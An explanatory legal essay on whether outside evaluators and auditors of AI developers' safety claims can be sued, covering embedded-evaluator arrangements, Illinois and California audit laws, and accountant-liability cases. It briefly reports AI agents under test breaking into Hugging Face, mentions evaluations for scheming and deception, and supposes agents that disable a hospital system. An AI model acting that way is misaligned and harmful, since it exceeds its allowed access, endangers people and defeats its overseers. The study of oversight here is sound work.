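# Legal liability and legal protection of those who vouch for AI developers' safety claims

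## Who vouches for AI safety claims, and who relies on them?

Companies that develop advanced AI models publish claims about how dangerous those models are, such as that a model gives no serious help to someone building a biological weapon or is unlikely to act against the people running it. They publish only part of the evidence. Outside organisations test the models or read some of the unpublished material, then tell the public whether the evidence supports the claims. An organisation or person who does this is an *attester*. Accountants who sign off a company's books and laboratories that certify kettles do similar work and face a similar legal problem. When an attester is careless and wrong, most of the people who lose money or get hurt never hired it. The law is unsettled on whether they can sue an AI attester, and on how far it protects an attester whose honest verdict displeases the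 developer.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an ambitious role for auditors, who would get deep and secure access to non-public information, check a developer's safety and security claims against it, and judge the developer's practices by outside standards. They name AI users, policymakers, investors and insurers as the people who need such checks, and they model the role on auditors in other industries who publish "trustworthy conclusions that outsiders can rely on". That aim has legal consequences, because courts deciding whether a speaker owed someone a duty of care often ask whether the speaker expected that person to rely on the statement.

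### The attesters

The most prominent attester is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit with fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, its term for a model covertly subverting its developer to pursue unintended goals. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and the nonprofit SecureBio tests what models can do in biology.

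Commercial firms do some of the same work. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, evaluates models for Anthropic. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* correctly describes Accenture as a consultancy, though CNBC counts it among "accounting and auditing firms". Accounting firms matter here mainly because they have attested to company accounts for generations, and much of the law on what an attester owes to outsiders grew out of suits against them.

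Individuals can also form a panel for a single job. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models, and OpenAI brought in two METR employees and one other researcher to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that they spent six days on site. The team wrote that it had so much material to review that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Any small team with that much material will leave some of it unread, and courts then have to decide which omissions were careless.

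### What they attest

The narrowest thing an attester can vouch for is a test result. OpenAI describes such testing as open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability. In one case from Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage and compared it with its recent predecessors. Such a result shows how one model behaved on one set of tests. Sometimes the tests were hurried. SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, one fewer than agreed, although AEF-1, the voluntary disclosure standard it follows, gives 20 business days or more as the time often necessary.

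An attester may instead vouch for the soundness of a developer's own risk report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, calls this a holistic review. The reviewer traces the argument from evidence to conclusion and looks for weak inferences, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum concedes that a reviewer who only reads documents learns how safeguards should work but sees little of how they work in practice. METR has done several such reviews for Anthropic. In its review of a pilot report, METR (2025) drew on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR could also consult a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the report with five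 passages that Anthropic had cut from the public text. METR tries to mark each place where non-public evidence shaped its conclusions.

Legal compliance is the newest kind of claim that auditors vouch for. In September 2026, California's governor signed one statute on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of AI auditors. Other legislatures are working on similar schemes. Certifying compliance differs from reviewing a risk report, since a developer can follow every rule and still have misjudged the danger.

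These attestations also differ in how much work lies behind them. Brundage and colleagues propose four *assurance levels*, or grades of confidence in an auditor's conclusion. They place the best current practice at the lowest level. They think the top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out material deception by the audited company only at the highest. An attester working today therefore takes much of what the developer says on trust, and the public relies on the attester.

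### Why the public cannot check for itself

Developers have legitimate reasons for withholding evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the information is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power, and that some would help malicious actors. For example, publishing a full account of how a model helped testers towards a pathogen could help others make one.

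A person with knowledge of past dealings between developers and evaluators told Reuters that what laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments over redactions (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Even an attester who sees such material may have to leave it out of what it publishes. Under its pilot with OpenAI, Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo says it can at least report a refusal to confirm, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

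The reader of an attestation usually gets a conclusion with some of the reasons missing. A reader who doubts it has to rely on the attester's reputation, and perhaps on the prospect that the attester would be held liable for a careless mistake, whereas an expert who doubts a published experiment can check its method and data.

### The pledges of September 2026

Until September, outside evaluators mostly got a pre-release model for a few days or a document to comment on. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of advanced models. As a first step, he committed his company to *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. He wanted them to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like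 access". On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document in which they agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

Evaluators set out what they thought the promises should mean in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners. The signatories ask for editorial control, access equal to that of senior staff doing comparable work, and protection from retaliation, including lawsuits. They would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect a short list of interests, including security and privacy. OpenAI published its own principles four days later. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these included time for the developer to fix problems before an assessor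 publishes them.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms with METR that come close to the September promise. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to those. SecureBio, on a lower tier, still needs approval to publish.

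OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are more limited. Transluce has six weeks and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo has four months, but its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A fourth assessor, the interpretability company Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it more of a contractor than an attester.

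Wider access is good for the public, but it also gives an evaluator more opportunities to be careless. An evaluator can't be blamed for missing a file that the developer never showed it, but it has a weaker excuse if it has a desk, a login and free access to the incident records. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference that bears directly on liability is that bank examiners work for the state, while Anthropic's evaluators are private bodies that Anthropic selects.

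### Who pays

There is no settled system for vouching for AI developers' safety claims, and evaluators are funded in different ways. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly and, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), expects each company to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture also promotes the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies under a separate business relationship. METR takes no payment from developers and relies on donations, with about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. It does receive free use of the models, and it has disclosed that this and its work on unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Transluce likewise declines a fee from OpenAI but lets it cover computing costs.

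Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists sees a precedent in bond ratings before the 2008 crash, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. Anthropic has said it also favours pooled or government funding in the long term. For now, most attesters either are paid by the developer or depend on donors and the developer's continued goodwill.

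### An example, and the law it needs

Take a nonprofit evaluator with $20 million in assets. A developer lets it read the unredacted version of a risk report that concludes that the risk from a new model is low. The nonprofit then publishes a three-page statement that the withheld material supports the "low risk" conclusion. Its staff had access to one set of incident logs and never opened it. Later, agents running on the model do the following:

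- (a) they cost a company $40 million, and that company had bought access to the model on the strength of the statement;
- (b) they cause the developer's shares to fall, so that its shareholders lose money;
- (c) they disable a hospital system, injuring patients who had never heard of the statement.

The form of the statement resembles METR's reviews for Anthropic; the carelessness and the harm are invented.

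None of these people has a contract with the nonprofit, so they would have to sue mainly in *tort*, the law that lets people recover compensation for wrongs other than breach of contract. The usual tort for careless conduct is negligence, which requires a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular person or class of people. If the nonprofit owed a claimant no such duty, the negligence claim fails however careless the work was.

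*Breach* means falling short of the care that a reasonably competent person would have taken in the same position. Leaving the logs unopened looks bad, but a court would also consider how much else the staff had to read, how long they had, and whether other evaluators would have opened the logs. Because the occupation is so young, the court would have little settled practice to compare theirs with.

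*Causation* means that the carelessness made a difference to the outcome. A claimant must show that opening the logs would have led to a different statement, which depends on what the logs contained, and that a different statement would have led to a different outcome. The company in (a) can say that it would not have bought access. The patients must show something harder to prove, for instance that an unfavourable verdict would have made the developer hold the model back. Courts also reject claims for harm too remote from the original mistake.

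The company would probably sue the nonprofit for *negligent misrepresentation*, because any harm the nonprofit caused came from a statement it published. Negligent misrepresentation is a false statement, made without reasonable care, that someone relies on and suffers a loss as a result. Fraud is more serious and requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. *Reliance* means that the claimant acted because of the statement, and courts generally require that doing so was reasonable. The company relied on the nonprofit's statement. Some shareholders may have read it before they bought shares, though most probably had not, and the patients certainly had not.

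Proving falsity can be difficult. If the logs contain nothing alarming, the withheld material supported the developer's conclusion, and the nonprofit was careless but correct. The claimant's best reply is that the statement also falsely implied that the nonprofit had looked at everything that mattered. American courts also usually confine this tort to people who supply information in the course of their business or profession, or with money at stake. An unpaid nonprofit could argue that it falls outside that group, but the argument is weak if vouching for developers is its regular work.

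The kind of harm matters as much as the kind of mistake. *Pure economic loss* is financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. The shareholders' loss is of this kind, and so is the company's $40 million loss if no injury or property damage caused it. Courts recognise a duty to avoid physical injury much more readily than a duty to protect strangers' finances. A falling crane can hurt only the people near it, whereas a misleading statement on a website can cause any number of readers to lose any amount of money. Businesses can also often protect themselves by contract. The company, unlike the patients, could have demanded a warranty from the developer or paid for its own review.

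The company relied on the nonprofit's statement but lost only money, and courts are reluctant to make a defendant repay financial losses to someone it had no dealings with. The patients suffered the kind of injury courts take most seriously, but they never relied on the statement. If the company won a judgment for its full $40 million, the nonprofit's $20 million in assets would cover at most half of it. The rest would go unpaid unless the nonprofit had insurance or the developer had promised to pay.

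## What do the AI audit laws say about the auditor's own liability?

In 2026 Illinois passed one law on AI auditing and California passed two. None of the three makes auditors liable to the people who rely on them or exempts auditors from suit, though either provision could have settled much of the nonprofit's case. The laws set out who must hire an auditor, how the auditor must work and whom the state can punish. Whether the company, the shareholders or the patients could recover money from a careless auditor still depends on ordinary tort law, though some details of the statutes would help or hurt their claims.

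| Law | Who must have an audit | What the auditor must do | Who faces a penalty | Suits by the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models, yearly from 2028 | Check compliance with section 10 and sign a report | The developer, through fines | No new right to sue; existing rights stay |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Register from 2029, disclose limitations, keep records | The auditor, through removal from the registry | No provision |
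| California SB 813 | Nobody | Meet the state's criteria for designation, report yearly | The auditor, through loss of designation | An audit is relevant evidence in suits over harm from AI; no provision on suits against auditors |

### Illinois SB 315

Only the Illinois law requires anyone to hire an auditor. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It borrows heavily from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out, neither of those requires an audit. Under the Act, the audit requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance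 with section 10 of the Act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

Section 10 mostly requires a developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It also forbids the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor who reports that a developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 is therefore arguably vouching for the honesty of its public risk claims as well as its procedures. To that extent, a compliance audit resembles a review of a risk report. The audit doesn't cover the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, which is in section 15.

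The auditor must work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" are written rules that the profession has developed over decades, but frontier AI has nothing comparable. While the bill was in committee, the Republican leader in the state senate, John Curran, complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that a lobbyist for the trade group TechNet made a similar complaint even after amendments had tightened the wording, warning that private actors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The final text requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, which presumably excludes Curran's neighbour. A court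 would still need expert witnesses to establish what a competent auditor does, such as how many incident logs to check.

Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove materials, and require the work to be done on its premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets and security, but an auditor sued three years later could have few notes to show what it read. The Act requires the developer, but not the auditor, to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years.

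The report must list the people who worked on the audit, describe their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature "certifying the results". Claimants can generally sue both the individual who committed a tort and the firm that employs them, so the signature identifies a possible second defendant. The Act does not expressly require the report to state what the auditor left unexamined, so readers would have to infer this from the description of what the auditor did examine.

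Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish on its website a high-level summary of the findings and the report itself with "appropriate redactions". It must also send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Two accounts of these duties leave out details. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists both publications but describes the officials as receiving "the audit report", without mentioning that their copy is redacted too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), which covers the Illinois bill briefly, mentions only the published summaries.

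If the public saw only a summary, a company that relied on it would have trouble blaming the auditor for its wording, because the summary is the developer's document. The report is the auditor's own statement, but the developer chooses what to redact. It must describe the character of the redactions and justify them by trade secrets, security, public safety or legal obligation. If it cut a paragraph in which the auditor qualified its conclusion, the public would read a more confident conclusion than the auditor wrote, and the Act gives the auditor no express right to object publicly.

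The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, along with any work papers that reach the agency or the attorney general. Such an exemption doesn't by itself block a subpoena, so the patients' lawyers might still obtain the papers once a suit was under way. But they would have only the redacted report when deciding whether to sue.

The penalties apply only to developers. The attorney general alone can seek them, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. One violation is failing to have a third party perform the independent audit that section 10 requires. If the auditor had a financial interest in the developer or lacked the necessary competence, the state would bring its case against the developer. The developer could then try to recover the fine from the auditor under their contract. This route to compensation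 is fairly simple, but a developer with an undeservedly favourable report has little reason to complain until it is fined.

Section 25 of SB 315 provides that nothing in the Act "shall be construed to establish a private right of action", which is an individual's entitlement to sue over the breach of a statute. The patients therefore cannot sue on the ground that someone violated the Act. They can still sue for negligence if the courts would have allowed it anyway, because section 30 preserves all "rights or remedies under existing law". Section 25 also excludes falls in share value from "damage to property", but only for the purposes of the Act, such as working out whether a risk passes the billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. This exclusion would not defeat a claim that the shareholders brought under some other law.

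### California AB 1405

California, by contrast, regulates AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. As of July 2026, the Assembly committee had found no enacted California law that required an independent AI audit. The governor signed AB 1405 in September, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) provides the signed text. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

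Whether the law applies to groups like METR depends on its definition of a covered audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes an earlier draft that covered only audits required by state statute. The enacted version covers any audit of internal controls, processes or systems that are "necessary for compliance with state law", and that wording does not exclude voluntary audits. SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an evaluator that checks whether a developer does so may be conducting a covered audit, even if it considers itself a research group. However, the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party", and a nonprofit that takes no fee and reports to the public could reasonably argue that it acts on nobody's behalf.

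Covered auditors have more specific duties than in Illinois. Their report must give the audit's scope, results and supporting documentation and, where appropriate, suggest remedies for any deficiency. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including "matters within the scope of the audit that were not assessed" and material gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor then signs a statement that the audit complied with the law.

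If the review by the nonprofit that never opened the incident logs were a covered audit, and the logs fell within its scope, the nonprofit would have to disclose that it had not assessed them. Failing to disclose this would breach the statute even if the logs were harmless, and would also make the signed statement untrue. That would considerably help a claimant, who would otherwise have to persuade a court that a three-page statement implied a complete review. But the report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. A company that never saw the report cannot easily claim to have relied on it.

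California requires auditors to keep what they gave the developer, and the documents needed to support their results, for at least ten years. These records can serve as evidence of whether an auditor was careful. The requirement may cause trouble for a firm that wants to use the same work in both California and Illinois, because an Illinois audit may take place under a ban on copying or retaining materials. The firm would then need the developer's consent to keep what California requires.

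The agency enforces the law through the registry of auditors. Any individual can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency keeps the report while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward. The agency may investigate but doesn't have to. It can remove an auditor for a violation and refer the matter to the attorney general or another enforcement body, but it must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The law also bars an auditor from retaliating against an employee who reports it to the state with reasonable cause to believe that it broke the rules. Nobody who reports misconduct gets compensation through this process.

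A licensed accountant satisfies the rules on reports and independence by following the profession's own standards, provided the report covers the required subject matter. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against accountants. Other auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". A court could therefore have a much clearer standard for judging an accounting firm than for judging a small technical nonprofit that did the same job equally badly.

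AB 1405 does not address lawsuits, so it neither creates nor rules out a right to sue auditors. It also has no *safe harbour*, a rule that shields someone from legal action if they meet stated conditions.

### SB 813 and the abandoned immunity

California lawmakers considered a broad immunity in the companion bill, SB 813. Under the March 2025 draft, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been an *affirmative defence* to claims for personal injury or property damage, so a defendant could have won by producing the certificate even if the claimant proved carelessness. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

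The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gave the example of a company that buys a certified self-driving system, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer under the bill. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, since the harshest penalty they faced under the bill was losing their designation. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself.

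The draft may have protected certifiers too, though most of the argument at the time was about developers. The defence applied in any "civil action asserting claims for personal injury or property damage caused by" an AI model, whoever the defendant was, and the committee read it as immunising "any party". On that reading, a careless certifier could have used its own certificate as a defence against the hospital patients' claims. The committee's analysis of the car crash is consistent with this, because it thought the attorney general might be the only party left for the family to pursue.

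The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A court would have assumed that the developer was careful unless the claimant overcame that assumption with contrary evidence. The presumption applied only in suits against developers, so the change removed any protection the defence might have given certifiers.

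Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent claimants, had argued that neither device was necessary in principle, because courts can already consider whether a defendant met a respectable standard and give that as much weight as it deserves. The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 comes close to that position. Under section 8898.4, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit took place under a standard the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from the "development, modification, or use" of an AI system.

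An auditor that only reads documents and interviews staff does not develop, modify or use the model in any ordinary sense, so this clause does not directly govern a suit against it. The clause could still draw the auditor into litigation. If the patients sued the developer, the developer would offer the audit as evidence that it had been careful. The patients' lawyers would attack the audit by asking what the auditor read, what it skipped and how long it spent. The auditor's staff would become witnesses, and whatever the lawyers learned about logs the auditor had not opened could support a separate claim against it. The clause makes the fact of an audit relevant and does not mention its result, but a court would be unlikely to ignore a damning result. Claimants would offer it as proof that the developer had been warned.

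Under a further provision, SB 813 does not "establish liability solely for failure to comply with a standard". The provision is not limited to developers, so it should also cover *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), the auditors that California designates as expert in assessing AI risk. An IVO that departs from a standard is therefore not automatically liable, but because the provision says "solely", a court could still treat the departure as one piece of evidence of carelessness.

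By January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must decide how to designate IVOs and how to suspend or drop them. It must consider material misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. Since SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, the main harm to an auditor that lost its designation would be to its reputation and to any business that depended on the designation.

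In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups had asked for more. They wrote that auditors should face "legal consequences for their misconduct, negligence, if not ethical violations", and that standards should let companies, shareholders, the public and the courts "evaluate and rely upon their reports". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter at length and took it as a sign that the real obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of rules for auditors. Developers have a financial interest in auditor liability, since a liable auditor could share the cost of damages. A claimant's lawyer could quote the passage about reliance, but it is weak evidence of what the legislature intended, because it comes from opponents of the bill and the enacted text does not promise the public that it can rely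 on the reports.

California may go further. In recommendations dated 18 November 2026, experts favoured licensing auditors and having the state assign them to developers. State assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and licensing could give courts a clearer professional standard to apply. Neither measure alone would determine whom a careless auditor must compensate.

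### Federal proposals, the White House Accord and Europe

A federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, follows the same pattern as the California laws. Members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the Assembly committee's outline, large developers would have to retain a federally licensed IVO twice a year. A new federal centre would write the IVOs' standards of practice, refer matters to the attorney general for enforcement, and suspend or revoke the licences of IVOs that broke the rules. The outline includes neither a right to compensation from an IVO nor immunity for IVOs.

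The White House Accord is weaker still as a source of liability, because it is voluntary and the companies that signed it are developers, not auditors. Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that it nevertheless has legal force through directors' duties. He is partly right. Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to their company, and Delaware courts have let shareholders sue on a company's behalf when its directors in bad faith failed to oversee a critical safety risk. Such a suit would be easier to bring if the board had publicly promised an outside audit and then not followed through.

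But bad faith is hard to prove, and a careless choice of auditor would not amount to it. Any damages would normally go to the company. The hospital patients could not sue over directors' duties, and the auditor would not owe those duties because it is not a director. So the accord may give shareholders some leverage over the boards of the companies that signed it without changing the auditor's liability.

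The European Union's AI Act comes closest to recognising that an attester could be liable. Article 31 requires "notified bodies", the organisations that check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale, to carry appropriate liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. This duty implies that claims are possible, but the article does not specify who may bring them or what they must prove, which leaves those questions to other law, chiefly that of the member states. Article 31 also covers a different kind of work from METR's. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not require them to hire a notified body to check the results.

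### What silence leaves in place

Judges made most of the law of negligence. Legislatures can change it, but courts generally presume that a legislature that wants to abolish an existing right to sue will say so clearly. Illinois removed the doubt with section 30. California's two laws have no equivalent clause, but the state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted this rule when it objected to the 2025 draft. Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 exempts auditors from it.

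The general rule does not decide the nonprofit's case, because the law usually limits claims for financial loss and remote harm. A statutory duty to publish, like the one in Illinois, also does not settle whether the auditor owes a duty to everyone who reads the report. If a duty does exist, the statutes could change how a claimant proves carelessness.

Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant lacked due care if the defendant broke a statute or regulation, the violation caused death or injury to a person or to property, the injury was of the kind the rule was meant to prevent, and the victim belonged to the class of people it was meant to protect. Suppose again that the nonprofit's review was a covered audit and that the nonprofit hid the unopened logs. The patients have the right kind of injury. They would have to argue that California regulated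 AI auditors to protect the public from dangerous systems, and the nonprofit would reply that the law protects developers from incompetent auditors, since the report goes to the developer. The patients could answer that any member of the public may report misconduct. Even if they won that argument, they would still have to show that the nonprofit owed them a duty and that disclosing the gap would have prevented the harm.

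The company with the $40 million loss probably could not rely on section 669, because its loss is purely financial. It would have to prove carelessness in the ordinary way, perhaps citing AB 1405's list of report contents as evidence of what a competent auditor discloses.

No court appears to have ruled yet on what an AI evaluator owes to outsiders. Illinois's first compulsory audits are not due until 2028, and California's registration requirement starts in 2029. If a case comes sooner, it will probably concern voluntary work like METR's and Apollo's. The judge would then have no audit statute to apply and would have to reason from older cases about others who vouched for things, starting with accountants.

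## When is an auditor liable to people who never hired it?

Lenders and investors have sued accountants over bad audits for about a century, usually after the audited company went bankrupt and the accounting firm was the only defendant left with money. Courts agree that accountants must take care towards the client that hired them and must not defraud anyone. They disagree about whether outsiders who lost money because of an honest but careless audit can sue. Some courts let almost no outsider sue, while a few have allowed claims from anyone the accountant should have expected to receive the report. In the nonprofit's case, whether the company that lost $40 million has a negligence claim depends largely on which rule the court follows.

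### Ultramares and the fear of unlimited liability

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer. The balance sheet showed a net worth of just over $1 million, but the company was insolvent. An employee had added $706,843 of fictitious sales to the ledger, and the auditors never checked the entry against the invoices. They gave the company 32 numbered copies of the certificate, knowing that it would show them to lenders. Nobody had told the auditors about Ultramares, a finance company that lent money on the strength of one of the copies. A jury awarded Ultramares about $187,000 for negligence.

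In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), the New York Court of Appeals accepted that the audit was careless but threw out the award. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that any slip could expose accountants to claims from an unknown number of people, for unknown sums and for an unknown length of time. Nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v. Shepard*, he had let a buyer of beans recover from public weighers who certified the wrong weight. The weighers had sent the buyer a copy of the certificate, and the weighing was done solely to determine his payment. Unlike the auditors in *Ultramares*, the weighers knew who would rely on their work and could estimate how much money was at stake.

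Cardozo's worry applies even more strongly to the nonprofit's three pages, which anyone can still read online years after it wrote them.

However, *Ultramares* protects attesters less than its reputation suggests, because the court also ordered a new trial for fraud. The auditors had certified as fact that the balance sheet matched the books. If they had not looked, they had claimed knowledge they lacked, and sincere belief would not excuse them. They replied that they had checked a sample of about 200 invoices. Cardozo thought sampling was probably adequate for ordinary entries, but the auditors did not claim that their sample included any of the 17 invoices behind the fictitious entry, and the circumstances of that entry should have put them on guard.

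The nonprofit could face the same argument. It stated that "the withheld material" supported the developer's conclusion, which a reader could take to mean that its staff had examined that material. If the staff knew they had skipped the incident logs, a jury might find that they claimed knowledge they didn't have. The company could then sue for fraud without showing any special relationship with the nonprofit. The nonprofit would answer that it gave an honest opinion based on a sensible selection of documents. That answer would be much stronger if nothing its staff read had given them reason to check the logs.

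### How close must the outsider be?

*Privity* is the relationship between the parties to a contract. New York lets an outsider sue for a careless audit only if there is *near-privity*, a link so close that courts treat it almost like a contract. *Credit Alliance Corp. v. Arthur Andersen & Co.* (1985), also from the New York Court of Appeals, requires the outsider to show that the accountants:

- knew that their reports would serve a particular purpose;
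- knew that a particular party was meant to rely on the reports for that purpose;
- did something that linked them to that party and showed that they understood its reliance.

The court decided two disputes together. In one, lenders had required audited accounts before extending more credit to L. B. Smith, and they alleged that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, knew this. The lenders lost because they did not claim that Andersen had ever dealt with them or had prepared its reports for use in their credit decisions. In the other, the accountants Strauhs & Kaye had met and corresponded with European American Bank throughout its loans to their client, discussing the value of the client's inventory and the bank's need for their figures. The court let the bank's claim proceed.

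Later New York decisions have applied the third condition strictly. In *Security Pacific v. Peat Marwick*, a lender that claimed losses of at least $8 million had telephoned the auditors, but the unsolicited call was not enough. In *Carter v Carlis*, the claimants had paid some of the auditor's fees directly, and the court held that payment without any communication did not create near-privity. So companies that paid into a common fund for AI evaluators, as Siegel-Singh proposes, would not gain a right to sue in New York through payment alone. New York courts have also applied the test to engineers, and the Court of Appeals restated it in *Sykes v RFD Third Ave. 1 Assoc.* in 2010.

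Many other states follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatement is a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and lawyers. Courts are not bound by it but often adopt its rules. Under section 552(2), an outsider does not have to show the linking conduct that New York requires. To recover, the outsider must belong to a limited group that the auditor intends to guide with its information, or knows that its client intends to guide. The loss must also come from the transaction that the auditor had in mind or a substantially similar one.

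The examples published with the section show the limits of this liability. If a client tells its auditor that it needs the audit to borrow $50,000 from a bank, the auditor owes a duty to the bank that makes the loan, even if nobody named that bank. If the client orders an ordinary annual audit without mentioning a purpose, a bank that later relies on it to make a loan has no claim, even though every auditor knows that banks read audits. A reader who was considering selling goods to the client on credit but bought control of the client instead also has no claim, because the auditor had agreed to a much smaller risk.

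The company in the running example would struggle under section 552(2). The nonprofit published its statement for everyone, so the statement resembles an ordinary annual audit. The company's best argument is that a review of one model naturally guides a limited group, the businesses deciding whether to buy access to that model. It could also cite any public description of the nonprofit's role that names AI users as people who should rely on its work. But the nonprofit didn't know how many buyers there would be or what they would do with the model. The claim would be much stronger if the developer had told the nonprofit that it planned to send the statement to, for example, a dozen hospital groups negotiating contracts.

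### The short life of foreseeability

New Jersey's Supreme Court went much further in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983). Harry and Barry Rosenblum sold their catalogue showrooms to Giant Stores, a discount chain, in return for Giant shares. They said they had relied on accounts audited by Touche Ross, and that a Touche partner had told a merger meeting that Giant's year would probably be "the best in history". The partner denied saying this. Giant had invented assets and hidden debts, and its shares became worthless.

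The court held that an auditor owes a duty to everyone it should reasonably foresee receiving the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose. It compared audits to products, reasoning that a carmaker can be liable for a dangerous car even if the injured driver bought it from a dealer, and saw no good reason to give accountants a defence that carmakers lack. It added that federal securities law already exposed accountants to claims from people who had not hired them, that accountants seemed able to buy insurance, and that they could pass the cost on to their clients.

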